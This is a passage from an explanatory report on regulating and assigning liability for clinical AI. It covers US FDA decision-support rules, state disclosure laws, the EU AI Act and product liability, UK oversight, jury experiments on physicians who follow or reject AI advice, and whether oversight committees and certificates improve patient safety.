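4. let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software

The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January with the current *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The revision relaxed the treatment of software that gives a single recommendation, which previously had to offer several options to qualify. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), such software can now count as exempt. Covington reads the change more narrowly, as the FDA keeping its interpretation of the law but not enforcing it where only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term the FDA did not define. The difference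 matters to a buyer because the FDA could change its enforcement policy without the law changing.

The exemption fits urgent care poorly. According to Cooley, the FDA's examples of devices include software whose recommendations need a response within about 24 hours. The urgent-care service uses one AI for drafts that would probably fall into this group, such as an instruction for a clinician to arrange a heart tracing that night, and for drafts that might not, such as advice about a sore throat.

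The exemption also covers only recommendations to health professionals. The FDA says its existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers, but the January revision added nothing on symptom checkers or health chatbots. Because the urgent-care AI questions patients directly, the service should ask its supplier to state in writing which functions the FDA has authorised and why any others do not need authorisation. If the service built the AI itself, it may have a manufacturer's duties.

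The fourth condition concerns what the software enables clinicians to do, so an AI can meet it by showing the full conversation, even if busy reviewers rarely open it. The FDA is stricter about urgent decisions partly because of automation bias. Cooley objects that the FDA's only citation for this is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The citation is weak, but the trials by Qazi and colleagues, in which physicians used an LLM, showed that the concern is sound.

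#### Generative AI and planned changes

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper proposes rating risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output (summarised in Covington, 2026). The FDA (2026) took comments until 19 October. Bettelheim reports that device makers want the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid extra monitoring that ignores a product's actual risk. The paper does not change what a deployer must do now.

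A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, describing the model updates it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new submission each time. A device that adapts as it operates needs either such a plan or a new filing for each adaptation, according to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*. A hospital should ask for the plan, because it lists the updates that may arrive without further FDA review. The hospital still has to test those updates on its own patients.

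Much clinical AI falls outside this system. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations 2026* (2026) notes that no national policy or governance structure guides the use of AI that is not a medical device.

#### Accreditation and state law

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, tried to fill part of this gap in September 2025. It published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. The two organisations also announced plans for a voluntary certification. The reporting element may be the most useful for the urgent-care service, because a fault that affects one patient a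 month at each of 20 providers is hard for any of them to recognise alone.

State laws are binding and vary. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires health facilities and practices to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a person. In a chat, the label must stay visible throughout. A message is exempt if a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. In California, the urgent-care service would therefore have to label the AI's questions but not necessarily the final advice. Because the exemption applies even if the provider misses errors, the service should disclose the AI's part in the advice anyway.

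Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners to review records created by AI and to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. Illinois's 2025 law on psychotherapy goes further, forbidding AI to make independent therapeutic decisions and requiring a licensed professional to approve any therapeutic recommendation it generates. A service that covers several states could adopt the strictest rule everywhere, which costs more but means clinicians don't have to remember which rule applies.

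### Rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is, or is part of, a medical device that an independent body must assess. Under EU device law, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment. The Act also lists systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses, such as triage, to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

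From then, deployers of high-risk AI must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. They must keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. If they control its input data, they must also make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose.

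Suppliers must design the AI so that overseers can override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. But awareness is not enough, since flawed advice misled even the physicians trained in AI in Qazi's first trial. A service could therefore meet the awareness rule and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

During the postponement, medical AI is still subject to device law, which requires clinical evidence before sale and surveillance afterwards. The Act overlaps with device law, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's high-risk requirements and regulating them mainly through device law. Hospitals preparing for 2028 should therefore start with duties that would make sense under either system, such as keeping logs and training overseers.

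In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, in which it works with selected companies to test ways of regulating products that are difficult to regulate. One early project examined a system for detecting drift in other AIs. Taking part does not mean a product has been approved, so a hospital should not accept it as evidence of safety. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend new rules. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, is one of the researchers in the Penda trial.

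The most specific UK duty for deployers comes from an older safety standard, DCB0160. It requires health organisations in England that introduce health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case. The hazard list for the urgent-care service would be a reasonable start on the hazard log.

### Patients abroad and chatbots outside any approval

A telemedicine patient can cross a state or national border without telling anyone, and this can change which laws apply. US states generally require a clinician to be licensed in the state where the patient is during the consultation. Utah's waiver for prescription renewals, for example, has no effect in Nevada. The EU's device law covers diagnostic and therapeutic services offered online to people in the EU, and the AI Act can apply to a company outside the EU if people use its AI's output in the EU.

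The urgent-care app should therefore ask for the patient's location before asking about symptoms. Location also matters for safety, since a patient in Paris needs the French emergency number and might not find a medicine under its American name. If the service isn't allowed to treat her there, it should still tell her how to get urgent help.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to control. Nearly 70% of physicians used AI tools in 2024, up from 38% in 2023, according to AMA survey data cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA issues AI guidance for health systems*. The AMA's toolkit advises organisations to state which uses they permit and prohibit. A ban alone will probably lead some staff to use chatbots on their own phones, where the organisation has no log and patients' data may reach a company with no duty to protect it as medical records. Providing an equally convenient approved tool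 would work better.

A clinic that gives a general-purpose chatbot a medical job may also take on the supplier's legal duties without expecting to. The AI Act assigns these duties to any organisation that changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI so that it becomes high-risk.

Patients also use chatbots, and no committee can forbid it. The woman with the burning pain may have waited three days because she followed a chatbot's advice to try antacids. When taking a history, clinicians should ask what advice the patient has already received, from a person or an AI.

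### Two lawsuits

Suppose the patient has a heart attack two days after the service told her she had reflux, and she sues in the United States. The AI was wrong and the clinician agreed with it. The patient would have to show that the clinician's care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused her injury. In *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024), the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen says those are the central questions, and the reason for the decision, such as automation bias, matters less. The clinician can't defend herself just by pointing out that the AI agreed. The stairs came up in the conversation, and a jury may think a careful doctor would have read it.

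In the second lawsuit, the AI recommended an emergency visit and the clinician changed this to "see your doctor this week". The patient's lawyer now has a written warning that the clinician rejected. According to Cohen, the defence would not want a jury to hear a physician admit under cross-examination to ignoring alerts that would have saved the patient.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 US adults short accounts of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it. The difference between 56% and 50% could be chance, so agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist little clear protection compared with working without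 it. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient towards the radiologist.

An earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), asked 2,000 US adults about a physician whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. But when it had recommended an unusual dose, they did not judge the physician more favourably for rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose. Participants in both studies read short summaries, without the lawyers, expert witnesses and deliberation of a real trial.

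These results give clinicians a reason to defer to the AI even when they doubt it, and hindsight adds to the pressure. In the earlier example of a rare condition, only one warning in 12 was right. A clinician who overrode all 12 would be right 11 times, but only the patient whose warning was correct would have a reason to sue. The service should therefore record how often its AI's warnings are false, to help reviewers decide and to give a court context. It should also ask clinicians for a short reason whenever they lower the urgency.

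### Who should carry the responsibility

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, holds physicians responsible when they use AI. According to Payne's account of its 2024 guidance, this includes cases where their employer supplied the AI. In the guidance, the Federation expects physicians to explain their reasoning whether or not they follow the AI's advice, and it treats "failure to apply human judgment to any output of AI" as a breach of professional duty. State boards may adopt, change or ignore the guidance.

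Requiring clinicians to explain their decisions whether they agree or disagree with the AI has the advantage of not favouring agreement, whereas jurors seem to reward it. But at one minute each, 1,000 explanations a day would take the urgent-care service's clinicians nearly 17 hours in total, and most would probably become stock phrases.

The AMA objected to the guidance at the time. In October 2026 it proposed an alternative framework, which divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and criticises vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA argues that physicians should not be expected to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for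 clinical AI*).

In November the AMA turned this into demands for legislation. Bettelheim reports that it wants:

- protection for physicians when an AI harms a patient although they used it as intended
- a duty on AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose limitations and performance data
- liability for hospitals, insurers and others that require the use of a particular AI, if this leads to a harmful error

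In the first lawsuit, much depends on whether the clinician used the AI "as intended". The service requires clinicians to check the draft against the conversation. She did not open the conversation, so she arguably did not use the AI as intended. But if the causes were those in the earlier root-cause review, including a long queue and an update that shortened the AI's summaries, the service and the supplier contributed too. It would be unfair to hold her solely responsible, though it is hard to say that she did nothing wrong.

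The AMA represents doctors and, unsurprisingly, its proposals would move liability away from them. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance. In 2024, Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, suggested the better principle of holding responsible whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. Under that principle, the supplier is responsible for a faulty update, the service for the workload, and the clinician for reading a warning and dismissing it without a reason.

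A patient can still go uncompensated if each party blames the others. Cohen writes in Medical Brief that patients may be unable to find out how the AI works, propose a reasonable alternative design or prove that the AI caused the harm, and that contracts may already have shifted liability from one company to another. Protecting physicians from liability could make this worse if the protection took effect before the insurance requirement, so the AMA's proposals are much easier to defend together than separately.

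The EU is making it easier to sue the developer. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defect even if they weren't careless, and a contract can't remove this liability to injured people. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. A licence like the one in the Alabama case would give a developer less protection in the EU, though the patient's own doctor could still be liable under national law.

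### Do committees and certificates make care safer?

A sceptic could say that these arrangements only produce paperwork. Suppose two services have the same committee, policies and certificate, but reviewers catch 30% of the AI's serious errors at one and 90% at the other. At the error rates used earlier, about 19 patients a day receive seriously wrong advice from the first service and seven from the second. An inspector who checks only whether each service has a monitoring policy could not tell them apart. Duke's published account describes how the process works but does not compare patients' health with and without it.

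Defenders of procedure can reply that without it nobody would know either error rate. Someone has to order the audit, pay for the experts and keep the logs. Some hospitals in the national survey did not know whether they monitored any of their models. Testing before approval can't replace this work. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's view that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for traditional testing to be practical.

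Safety needs procedure, but a certificate would be much more informative if it also included results. It could state the residual error rate with its confidence interval, the share of errors planted as a test that reviewers catch, and the time staff took to switch the AI off in the last drill. An organisation that needed good figures to keep its certificate would be tempted to audit easy cases, so someone outside the organisation should choose the cases.

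A committee can also examine its own record. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that reviewers who almost never override an AI may be approving its work automatically, and the same could be true of a committee that has never refused a request, narrowed a use or withdrawn an approval. The committee could test itself by including a fictitious request in its normal papers. The request would describe an AI with good average accuracy but no results for patients over 75, and the test would be whether anyone asks about the missing results.
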